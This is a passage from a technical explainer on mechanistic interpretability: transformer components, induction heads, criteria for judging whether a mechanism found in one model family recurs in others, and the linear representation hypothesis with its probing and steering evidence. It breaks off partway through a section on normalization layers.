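# What makes a theoretical prediction about transformer internals credible across model families

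## What a prediction about a transformer's internals says, and which models it covers

A large language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Almost all current ones are transformers, a design Google researchers introduced in 2017. Developers choose the design and the training data, and training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network predicts real text well. Nobody specifies what the finished network computes between input and output. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work this out from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes as it runs.

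Researchers often make general claims, such as that transformers store concepts as directions in space or that a certain kind of component forms early in training. Such claims usually rest on a derivation from simplified equations or a study of a few small models, so readers have to decide how far to believe them about a model that nobody had examined at the time. That depends on the evidence, but also on exactly what the claim predicts and for which models.

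### The parts of a transformer

For each token position the network keeps one vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream. It starts as an embedding of the token, and every layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

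Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier blocks. A researcher can therefore ask what each block contributed.

The attention block moves information between positions. It contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies the stream at position $t$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. The match score between position $t$ and a position $s$ no later than $t$ is the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. The softmax function turns these scores into weights:

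$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp\left(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}.$$

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head uses them to average the values, multiplies the result by a fourth matrix $W_O$, and adds the product to the stream at $t$. The block's output is the sum of its heads' outputs.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ maps the vector $h$ to a larger width, $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original width.

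A normalization layer rescales the stream before each block reads it. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, while RMSNorm only divides by their root mean square. The layer equations above omit this step, as Barez and colleagues do for simplicity.

### What differs from one model to the next

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, defines a model instance as a system with a particular architecture, set of starting weights and training dataset. The definition should also include the training recipe, which covers settings such as the optimizer (the rule for adjusting weights) and the batch size, because changing the recipe alone can keep a mechanism from forming. The starting weights are random and are fixed by a number called the seed, so training the same architecture on the same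 data from another seed gives a second instance. A model family, such as Pythia, Llama, Qwen or Gemma, is a set of models that one developer released with a shared architecture and recipe, usually in several sizes.

Model families differ in nearly every part of the design. In multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values, whereas in grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set, which saves memory. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a recent design in full. Its 16 query heads share 4 key and value heads, RMSNorm replaces LayerNorm, and another RMSNorm rescales queries and keys to keep the match scores from growing too large.

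Model families also differ in how they represent word order, which the attention formula reflects only through the rule that a position cannot attend to later ones. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position. Llama and many other newer families use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents software for finding circuits, notes that Pythia and Phi-2 compute attention and MLP in parallel instead of in turn, and that Gemma 2 caps the size of its logits, the raw scores before a softmax.

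Some models replace the single MLP with a mixture of experts, a set of MLPs from which a small router picks a few for each token. Mixtral 8×7B uses 2 of 8, so only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion parameters are active at a time, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Families also differ in their training data and in their tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, so "the previous token" can mean a different stretch of text in two models.

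Size comparisons can hide such differences. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) uses three sizes of one Llama-style design, but the model with 360 million parameters has multi-head attention and the models with 1.3 and 3.1 billion have grouped-query attention. Comparing the smallest with the largest would therefore vary both size and attention type.

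### Mechanisms and the tools for finding them

A feature is a pattern in the activations that represents a concept. The concept has a linear representation if the pattern is a fixed direction, so that a researcher can read or change the concept with linear operations. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, as directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues treat both ideas as hypotheses that hold in some settings and fail in others. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo superposition. It approximates an activation vector $h$ as $Dz$, where $D$ is a large learned dictionary of directions and only a few entries of $z$ are nonzero.

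A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that researchers train to read a property such as part of speech from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether the model uses it, researchers need an intervention, in which they change an activation or remove a component (an ablation) during a run and check whether the output changes as predicted. One kind of intervention adds a vector, called a steering vector, to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour.

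A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that is thought to carry out a task. The most studied circuit contains the induction head. Suppose a text contains "Ada Byron" and later "Ada" again, each name being one token. A previous-token head in an early layer writes information about "Ada" into the residual stream at "Byron". At the second "Ada", the query of an induction head in a later layer matches that information, so the head attends to "Byron" and raises the probability that "Byron" comes next. Researchers usually detect induction heads with the prefix-matching score. They feed the model a random sequence of tokens followed by a copy of itself, and measure how much a head attends from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first.

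### Kinds of prediction, and what would refute them

The weakest prediction about induction heads is that some model has them. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) makes this claim for OLMo 1B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, and identifies three heads. The claim would have failed if removing those heads had made no difference, or no more difference than removing random heads from the same layers. Failing to find such heads in another model would not have counted against it. Accuracy on a synthetic induction task fell from 1.00% to 0.05% without the three heads and rose to 2.20% without the random ones. The effect is in the predicted direction but small in absolute terms, because the model could hardly do the task to begin with.

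The prediction that all models have induction heads is much easier to refute, since one counterexample is enough. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found several in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained two-layer, GPT-2-style models with 50 million parameters on web text and varied the context size, the number of tokens in each training sequence. No induction heads formed at 16 tokens or fewer. They then trained 60 models on text with controlled repetition. No induction heads formed when a repeated token had only a one-in-ten chance of being followed by the same token as before, however often tokens repeated. The prediction must therefore be narrowed to models with at least two layers, long enough contexts and enough dependable repetition in the training data. The narrower prediction is also more useful because it specifies which models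 it covers.

Other predictions concern which layers contain the induction heads. Earlier work on OPT-66B, a model from Meta, reported that they cluster in the middle and deep layers. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) measured induction scores in a Llama, a Mistral, a Qwen and a Gemma model and found very different distributions over the layers, which is evidence against clustering as a general rule. The number of heads involved also seems to vary. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) reports that scores are scattered over many heads in Pythia and concentrated in fewer in Qwen2.5.

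On when the heads form, Aoyama and colleagues offer a formula. The number of training tokens at which induction heads appear is

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the context size. Model size drops out. For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens the formula gives about 46 million tokens, and for Pythia's batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens about 820 million. A model whose heads appeared at a very different count would refute it. Predicted and observed points correlate at 0.986 for models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, but the coefficients come from a regression on observed runs, so this number measures fit more than foresight. All the models were GPT-2 or Pythia models. The first public checkpoint of OLMo comes after 4 billion tokens, probably too late to see the heads form.

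A prediction about timing also needs a stated measure of training progress. By the same formula, halving the batch size makes the heads form after about 29% more weight updates but about 35% fewer tokens, which is later by the first measure and earlier by the second. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) uses a third measure, the share of the training run, and reports that induction and previous-token circuits formed within the first 0.3–2% of training tokens in three models of roughly 1 billion parameters. A developer could change that percentage just by planning a longer run.

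Predictions of a value run the greatest risk of being refuted. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) defines a quantity ρ, computed only from a head's weights, and interprets a low ρ as weak dependence on rotary position encoding (RoPE). It predicts that induction heads have a low ρ. In four RoPE models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and the induction score lay between −0.55 and −0.74, and the ten strongest induction heads always fell in the lowest 7–30% of ρ values. The paper treats low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction, so a strong induction head with a high ρ would refute the prediction, but a low-ρ head that does something else would not. The prediction does not cover GPT-2, which has no rotary encoding.

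### What makes a mechanism in two models "the same"

To claim that a mechanism recurs in another model, one needs a test for whether two components are the same. A component's layer and head number can't serve as that test. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in Pythia-14M, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4, and asks what this implies for the same model retrained from another seed. It implies nothing about heads 1 and 2 in particular. An attention block adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping the two heads along with their weights would leave the model's computation unchanged. (Under grouped-query attention, heads that share keys and values have to move together, but the numbering is just as arbitrary.) Which head ends up with which job is therefore an accident of the starting weights. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* identifies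 head 4 of layer 4 and heads 0 and 1 of layer 7 as induction heads in Pythia 1B, and head 11 of layer 2, head 12 of layer 4 and head 8 of layer 12 in OLMo 1B. The layer number does carry meaning, because layers run in a fixed order.

No two brains match cell for cell, so neuroscientists compare them along several axes, and Trott borrows this approach for models. Two mechanisms are functionally the same if they meet the same functional definition, wherever they are; knocking out either should then damage the same behaviour. They are developmentally the same if they form at similar points in training. They are positionally the same if they are in the same layer, counted either absolutely or as a fraction of the model's depth. They are relationally the same if they have similar connections to other components, for instance when heads of one kind regularly appear in the layer after heads of another.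 They are configurationally the same if their weights or activations have a similar geometry.

Trott judged in 2025 that induction heads correspond across models in the first four senses. The differences between Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma weaken the positional claim, and the relational claim is true largely by definition, because a circuit without a previous-token head would not be called an induction circuit. Trott knew of no study of induction heads in the configurational sense, but the 2026 results on ρ are evidence of that kind.

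Models can agree in one of these senses but not in another. In Trott's own measurements on Pythia, heads that attend to the previous token were regular in when they appeared but much less regular in where. Trott regards agreement in function as probably the only kind that is strictly necessary. Agreement in the other senses adds confidence that the mechanism is the same, and a disagreement can be informative if it goes with a known difference between the models. Function is also the most laborious to establish, because researchers have to intervene on a head to learn what it does for the output, which they can't learn from its attention pattern alone.

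Earlier work discussed the same problem under the name universality. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) separated a strong form, in which the same features and circuits arise in all models with similar training, from a weak form, in which models share common principles but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way. Its experiments on small networks that learned to combine elements of mathematical groups supported the weak form and gave evidence against the strong one. Barez and colleagues make nearly the same distinction. Under their weak universality, independently trained models learn the same algorithms, and under strong universality, their internal representations also converge on one form. They find support for the weak form in recurring attention patterns and circuits. The evidence for the strong form comes mostly from measures of similarity between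 representations, and recent studies have found those results fragile. If only the weak form holds, a researcher who knows how one model does a task will know what to look for in another model but will still have to find it there.

### How few models the field has studied

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) observed that the vast majority of research had gone into three families of models: convolutional networks for images, text models based on BERT and text models based on GPT. "Family" here is broader than one developer's releases. They considered it still a somewhat open question whether the findings carry over to other models. They added that researchers who study only transformers cannot tell which of their observations are specific to transformers.

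The range of models has since widened. *CircuitKIT* applies one search method to GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Phi-2. The largest of the six has 2.8 billion parameters, so they add variety in design but hardly any in size. Trott raises the more basic difficulty that the available models are not a representative sample, and nobody has said what population they are meant to represent. Developers release them for commercial or research reasons, mostly at one seed and without intermediate checkpoints.

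Trott argues that even if software can examine each new model directly, researchers will still need a theory of which models are alike, and in what respect, to make sense of the many circuits it finds. Such software can be quick (the searches in *CircuitKIT* took between 86 and 366 seconds each), but it needs the weights, which the developers of many leading models don't release.

### Falsifiable, reproducible, predictive

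*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets three standards for claims about a model's internals. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test or intervention could in principle prove it wrong. It is reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and the finding still holds under small changes and new kinds of input. It is predictive if, under stated conditions, it implies something testable that nobody has yet observed. The paper grades four families of methods against these standards, including concept bottleneck models, which are networks built to route their decisions through a list of human concepts.

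| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

No method meets all three standards. The grades are a position paper's judgement, based on individual cases rather than a count of successes and failures. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility partly because their features depend on their training text. In one case, a feature for refusing requests found with chat-formatted text did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

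The grades also apply to methods, and the same method can support both vague and exact claims. Attention fails every criterion in the table, yet Aoyama and colleagues' formula uses an attention score, predicts a number that could turn out wrong, and held up when they repeated six of their training configurations at three seeds. More important for generalization, a claim about a single model instance could meet all three standards and still give no indication of what to expect in another family. To do that, the claim has to specify which architectures, sizes, data and recipes it covers, and someone has to test it on models from that range that were not used to develop it.

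## Theory that assumes concepts are linear directions

Much of the theory about transformer internals assumes that concepts are directions in activation space. Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders depend on the same assumption, so they may fail in a new model where it doesn't hold. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counts 5 papers that had used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" by the end of 2022 and 612 by the end of 2025. Many of these papers don't test the hypothesis and cite it only to justify a linear method.

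The idea is older than transformers. In word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector, "queen" minus "king" is often close to "woman" minus "man", so adding "woman" minus "man" to "king" gives a vector near "queen". With GloVe, a widely used set of word embeddings, this method solved 75% of the analogies in the early tests but fewer than 30% in BATS, a larger and more varied set.

### Strong, weak and causal versions

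The strong version of the hypothesis is that every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction, and the weak version is that some features do. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, but the weak version is almost impossible to refute because its defenders can always reply that the failed feature was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues find that most papers rely on the weak version, usually without saying so.

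*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) gives a third, causal version of the hypothesis. The paper treats a concept as something about a text that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the gender of the person described. Pairs of words that differ only in this respect ("king" and "queen", "man" and "woman") define the concept. The hypothesis consists of three claims: the differences within the pairs all point in the same direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a suitable vector changes the concept without changing unrelated ones. The paper proves connections between these claims, but only for the last vector the model computes before its prediction.

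### What follows from the output softmax

That vector, $e(x)$, is the residual stream at the last position of the text $x$, after all the layers and the final normalization. The model compares it with an "unembedding" vector $u(y)$ for each token $y$ in its vocabulary:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(e(x)\cdot u(y)\right)}{\sum_{y'} \exp\left(e(x)\cdot u(y')\right)}.$$

For two candidate tokens the denominator cancels, which leaves

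$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen}\mid x)}{P(\text{king}\mid x)} = e(x)\cdot\left(u(\text{queen})-u(\text{king})\right).$$

This equation holds in every model with such an output layer, whatever the model has learned. The hypothesis is needed only to compare pairs. If the difference of the unembedding vectors for every male–female pair is a positive multiple $\alpha$ of one direction $\bar u_W$, then the log-odds equal $\alpha\, e(x)\cdot \bar u_W$, so the same direction serves as a probe for all the pairs.

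Steering needs a second vector, $\bar e_W$, to add to $e(x)$. It must satisfy $\bar e_W \cdot \bar u_W > 0$, and $\bar e_W \cdot \bar u_Z = 0$ for each concept $Z$ that can vary independently of $W$. For example, gender and language vary independently across "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". Adding $c\,\bar e_W$ raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by $\alpha c\,\bar e_W\cdot\bar u_W$ and leaves the log-odds for $Z$ unchanged.

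The algebra is certain, but only experiments can show whether the pairs are parallel. Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, including verb forms, plurals, capitals and translations, with 4 to 63 word pairs for each. They estimated each concept's direction from all but one of its pairs, then projected the remaining pair onto it. For 26 concepts, the pairs aligned with the direction much better than 100,000 random word pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, as in "bus" and "seats".

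### The causal inner product

Cosines between concept directions are hard to interpret because the training objective does not determine the angles between the $u$ vectors. For any invertible matrix $A$, we can replace every $u(y)$ with $A\,u(y)$ and every $e(x)$ with $A^{-\top}e(x)$, where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $A$. This leaves every product $e(x)\cdot u(y)$, and therefore every probability, unchanged, but it can change the angles.

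Park and colleagues therefore look for a measure of angle that reflects meaning. They call an inner product causal if concepts that can vary independently are orthogonal under it. To find one, they assume that such concepts are uncorrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary: that a word is French says little about whether it refers to a woman. This leaves $d$ free parameters, for which they have no principle and choose the simplest values. The result is

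$$\langle u, u'\rangle_C = u^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1} u',$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(u)$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. Using this product amounts to whitening, which means rescaling the space until the vocabulary spreads equally in all directions and then measuring ordinary angles. It also links the two kinds of vector, since $\mathrm{Cov}(u)^{-1}\bar u_W$ is a steering vector for the concept. Researchers can thus compute a steering vector from pairs of words, without having to find pairs of prompts that differ in only one respect.

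In Llama 2, the method worked as predicted on prompts that call for the word "king". Adding the male–female vector after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word. Across 15 such prompts, adding the vector hardly changed the odds of "King" relative to "king".

The Euclidean inner product also worked fairly well in Llama 2, where it made most unrelated concepts nearly orthogonal. In Gemma 2B it did not reflect meaning at all, while the causal inner product still did. Park and colleagues suggest this may be because Gemma uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to predict output tokens. A researcher who studied only Llama 2 could easily have concluded that ordinary angles carry meaning in transformers generally.

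### Why training might make the pairs parallel

In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) try to derive the parallel differences that Park and colleagues assume. In their simplified model of language, all concepts are binary, and each token corresponds to one combination of concept values. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender.

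Their first argument concerns the contexts that leave a concept open. Let $\Delta_c$ be the difference between the unembedding vectors of two tokens that differ only in that concept, where $c$ stands for the values of all the others. Suppose the model has learned the same log-odds $\kappa$ for the concept in all these contexts and for every $c$. Then $e(x)\cdot\Delta_c = \kappa$ for each such context $x$, and subtracting two of these equations gives

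$$e(x)\cdot\left(\Delta_c-\Delta_{c'}\right)=0.$$

The differences therefore agree in every direction these contexts span. The condition holds if all concepts are statistically independent, but in real text they rarely are. Jiang and colleagues call the condition stringent.

The second argument uses the contexts that settle the concept, where tokens with the wrong value should get probability zero. A softmax can only approach zero as $e(x)\cdot\Delta_c$ grows without limit, so training keeps pushing the vectors apart. Gradient descent (repeated small steps that reduce the error) is known to converge towards the direction that separates two groups by the widest margin. All the pairs must separate the same two contexts, so their differences align and the cosines between them approach 1. If the vectors start orthogonal and equally long, the differences between the context vectors also align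 with that direction. The proof covers only the part of training in which each context settles a single concept.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosines were between 0.97 and 1.00. Jiang and colleagues then compared French and Spanish versions of the same book passages in Llama 2 7B. As the theory predicted, the average difference between the context vectors aligned better with matching word-pair directions than with unrelated ones. The cosines were lower than in the simulations, so the theory did not predict how strong the alignment would be in a real model.

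Attention and MLPs do not appear in these arguments. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure depends only on how a model learns to predict tokens, not on its architecture. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) instead attributes linear features that stay the same across contexts to architectural constraints. In a new model family with a redesigned attention block, linear structure should be unaffected if it comes from the training objective, but could disappear if the architecture is responsible.

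*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem that covers more than one model. If two models assign the same probabilities to text and meet some technical conditions, certain linear properties hold in both or in neither. The matrix $A$ above helps illustrate why, since multiplying by it changes angles but keeps parallel differences parallel. But models from different families do not assign the same probabilities, so the theorem does not show that a finding about Llama also holds for Gemma.

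### The guarantee covers only the last layer

All these derivations rely on the fact that nothing but a dot product stands between $e(x)$ and the softmax. In an earlier layer $\ell$, the activation $h_\ell$ still has to pass through attention blocks, MLPs and normalization. If $F$ stands for all that remaining computation, the log-odds are

$$F(h_\ell)\cdot\left(u(\text{queen})-u(\text{king})\right),$$

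which is linear in $F(h_\ell)$ but generally not in $h_\ell$. Park and colleagues say plainly that they do not address intermediate layers. It remains trivially true in any layer that adding $\alpha v$ to an activation raises its dot product with $v$ by $\alpha\lVert v\rVert^2$, but this says nothing about the model's output.

Yet experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle of the network. A survey by Lee and colleagues reports that probing and steering for sentiment and political perspective work best in the middle layers and decline towards the end. A study of hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and similar traits got its best results at layer 15 of 28, whereas several of the known non-linear representations were in the last layer. Other work offers reasons why middle layers hold more useful representations in general, but according to the survey nobody has explained why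 those representations should be more linear. The proofs therefore cannot justify the usual practice of probing and steering in middle layers, which has to rest on experiments in those layers.

### Are orthogonal concepts evidence of anything?

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extends the causal inner product to hierarchies of concepts. It predicts that the vector for "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". It also predicts that sibling categories, such as kinds of animal, form the corners of a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to more dimensions. Both predictions appeared to hold in Gemma 2B.

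Golechha and Nandi (2024), in *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, ran the same code on two other sets of words. One grouped words for emotions, and the other had five "categories" of about a hundred unrelated words each, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "cactus". The plots looked much like those for animals. Joy appeared orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions, and the nonsense categories also formed simplices.

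Chance explains much of this. The cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.02 for the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma 2B, so random directions are nearly orthogonal. Whitening strengthens the effect. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a vocabulary of six letters in a space of six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors exactly orthogonal, so the predicted relations hold for any hierarchy, even an invented one. Real vocabularies are much larger than the number of dimensions, so the relations hold only approximately. The paper also reports the same geometry with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

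An author of the hierarchy paper replied in the comments on the first critique that estimating both vectors directly gave a cosine of 0.22 between joy and sadness, so they were neither opposite nor quite orthogonal. The authors also added baselines. One replaced the parent concept with a random one, which destroyed the orthogonality. This was expected, because for a random vector $r$ that is nearly orthogonal to the vector $m$ for "mammal", the product $(m-r)\cdot r$ is about $-\lVert r\rVert^2$, which is never close to zero. A better baseline shuffled the unembedding vectors among the tokens. At first the orthogonality remained after the shuffling, because the words for "mammal" are also among the words for "animal". When the authors estimated the two vectors from separate sets of words, the orthogonality disappeared in the shuffled data and remained in the real data.

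That last comparison is evidence that a hierarchy of meanings has some effect on the geometry. A cosine near zero between unrelated concepts is almost no evidence, which weakens part of the evidence from Llama 2. Jiang and colleagues' simulations support this objection, because concepts were nearly orthogonal even when they were statistically dependent. In the 27-concept study, groups of related concepts did have cosines well above zero, but many of those concepts share words. "Accepts" minus "accept" and "accepted" minus "accept" both subtract "accept", so they would correlate even if the word vectors were random. These objections do not affect the finding that pairs for one concept are parallel, because random directions in many dimensions are not parallel and Park and colleagues compared these pairs with random ones. They do not affect the steering results either.

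### Circles, spirals and shells

Some features are not single directions. Lee and colleagues list several cases that refute the strong version. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on one circle and the months of the year on another. A single direction can't represent this order, because it would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, so the example refutes the idea of one direction per concept. The circle lies in a plane, though, and a linear map preserves planes just as it preserves lines. Linear decoding also remains possible. Each day is a corner of a seven-sided figure, so a straight line can separate it from the other six, and a linear probe for "Monday" would succeed.

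Kantamneni and Tegmark found that GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B represent numbers on a spiral when adding two-digit numbers. A probe along the spiral's axis could read roughly how large a number is but would miss its position around the axis, which repeats as numbers increase. This non-linear pattern appeared in three model families, more than many linear findings have been shown in.

Csordás and colleagues found the most radical departure in gated recurrent units, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. These networks encoded a token's position in concentric shells. Each inner shell lies inside the outer ones, so no flat boundary can separate it from them. This refutes the strong version as a claim about neural networks in general, but not a version restricted to transformers.

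### Choosing the feature before testing it

A negative result can also come from testing the wrong feature. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT on records of the board game Othello until it could predict legal moves. The training data didn't include the rules or a picture of the board, but the model's activations contained the positions of the pieces. The representation seemed non-linear because linear probes for black and white pieces were only 62–75% accurate.

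In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used linear probes to classify pieces as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent), instead of as black or white. The probes reached 99% accuracy. The two sets of labels contain the same information if one knows whose turn it is, because a piece is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or if it is "yours" and white is to move. Color is therefore an exclusive-or of ownership and turn, which a linear probe cannot compute from separate directions for each.

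Redefining a feature after a failed test can also let defenders of the weak version escape refutation. Here the new definition was justified, because Nanda and colleagues could use the new directions to control which moves the model predicted. A prediction about a model that nobody has examined yet has to name the feature in advance, because "the board state is linear" would be false under one natural reading and true under another.

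Training data matter as well. Merullo and colleagues (2025), whose results Lee and colleagues summarize, tested relations between a subject and an object, such as a country and its capital. They called a relation linear if a fixed matrix $W$ and vector $b$ turn the subject's activation in a middle layer into the object's activation in the last layer:

$$h_{\text{object}} = W h_{\text{subject}} + b.$$

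In GPT-J and OLMo 7B, this tended to work for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training data, such as country and capital, and to fail for rarer combinations, such as company and chief executive. Earlier work had shown that models can know facts of the rarer kind well without representing them linearly. Frequency correlates with linearity, but it is not yet known whether frequency causes linearity. If the correlation holds elsewhere, a model family trained on different data should represent different relations linearly, which is a more specific prediction than the weak hypothesis gives. Checking this requires access to the training data, which most developers do not release.

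### What a change of coordinates preserves

A steering vector and a probe are both lists of $d$ numbers, and researchers often treat them as the same thing. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show why this is a mistake. Suppose one describes the same activations in new coordinates, $h' = Ah$. A steering vector $v$ is a difference between two activations, so it becomes $Av$. A probe $w$ has to give the same reading as before, and since

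$$(A^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ah) = w^\top A^{-1}A\,h = w\cdot h,$$

it becomes $A^{-\top}w$. Suppose both vectors are $(1,1)$ and $A$ stretches the first coordinate tenfold. The steering vector becomes $(10,1)$ and the probe $(0.1,1)$. Their dot product is still 2, but their cosine has fallen from 1 to about 0.2. One can identify a probe with a steering vector only after choosing a way to measure lengths and angles, which is what the causal inner product does for the last layer.

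In some places, the architecture allows such changes. An attention head uses its queries and keys only through their dot products. For any invertible matrix $\Lambda$, replacing the query matrix $W_Q$ with $\Lambda W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ with $\Lambda^{-\top}W_K$ leaves every dot product the same. The model then computes exactly the same function, but the cosine between two queries, or between two keys, can change. These cosines therefore depend on the particular set of weights, and a difference in them between two families may mean nothing. Rotary position encoding restricts the choice of $\Lambda$, but Yao and colleagues show that the conclusion still holds. It would need a new derivation for designs like OPEN-1B, which normalizes queries and keys before taking the dot product, because a general $\Lambda$ would then change the result. The transformation does not affect the residual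 stream, so the argument does not rule out comparing cosines there.

Different uses of a vector can also rest on different assumptions. To study how chat models refuse requests, Arditi and colleagues computed one difference between average activations. They added this vector to activations at its full length and, separately, removed everything along its direction, for which the length doesn't matter. Both interventions worked, and they reported them as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations but regard them as evidence about two different objects. Anyone comparing refusal in two model families would have to say whether the vectors should agree in both length and direction or only in direction. Similarity scores for whole representations require the same kind of choice.

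The distinction between the two kinds of vector also affects how many features a layer can hold. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, assume that an activation is a sum of $m$ feature vectors $a_j$ with coefficients between −1 and 1, of which at most $k$ are non-zero for any text. Each feature must also have a linear probe $b_i$ that recovers its coefficient with an error below $\epsilon$. For a fixed $\epsilon$, they prove that on the order of $k^2\log m$ dimensions are enough, and that at least on the order of $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log\frac{m}{k}$ are necessary. With non-linear decoding, about $k\log\frac{m}{k}$ would be enough. The number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as work on superposition in toy models had suggested, but linear decoding needs many more dimensions than non-linear decoding when many features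 are active at once. The probe for one feature must be nearly orthogonal to the vectors of the others, but the feature vectors may be strongly correlated with each other, which is another reason not to read much into the cosines between them. The theorem does not show whether training finds such an arrangement.

### A version that can fail

Lee and colleagues propose that every claim of linearity should fix four things: a model $M$, a location $l$ inside it, a feature $f$ and a distribution $\mathcal D$ of texts. It should also say which of two claims it makes. The first is about forming a representation. The feature is linearly represented if some $W$ and $b$ satisfy

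$$\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\left[\,\mathrm{loss}\left(W h_l(x)+b,\; f(x)\right)\right]\le \varepsilon,$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the activation at $l$, and the loss and the tolerance $\varepsilon$ are part of the definition of the feature. If the loss counts wrong answers, this just means that a linear probe reaches an accuracy of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The second claim is about use. The model uses the representation if a specified intervention at $l$ changes the output as it would change if the feature had a different value. A probe can support only the first claim.

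Applying this to Park and colleagues' results for Llama 2 shows how the evidence is distributed over two of their concepts.

| | French to Spanish | Male to female |
|---|---|---|
| Model and location | Llama 2 7B, after the last layer | Llama 2 7B, after the last layer |
| Texts | 432 passages from French and Spanish Wikipedia | 15 prompts that call for "king" |
| Formation | The direction separates the two languages | Not tested on male and female contexts |
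| Use | Served only as a control that should change nothing | Raises "queen" over "king", leaves "King" over "king" unchanged |

The experiments support formation for only one concept and use for only the other. The study also didn't specify in advance how much overlap between the French and Spanish passages would count as failure. The claim that "Llama 2 represents gender linearly" therefore goes beyond what the experiments tested, though these limits don't make the findings wrong.

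Specifying the model makes a claim testable but also limits it to that model. Researchers still have to test other families separately, as some later work has done for steering. The test on parallel word pairs needs only a model's vocabulary and unembedding matrix, so anyone could repeat it with little compute on every family with open weights, without running the models.

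## Theory that holds the size of activations fixed

The derivations for linear directions stop at the last layer partly because normalization layers, which divide a vector by a measure of its own size, are not linear. Theorists usually get around this by assuming the size is fixed. Some replace the divisor with a constant, and others place all activations on a sphere.

### The frozen-scale approximation

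For an activation $h$ with $d$ coordinates, the two common normalization layers compute

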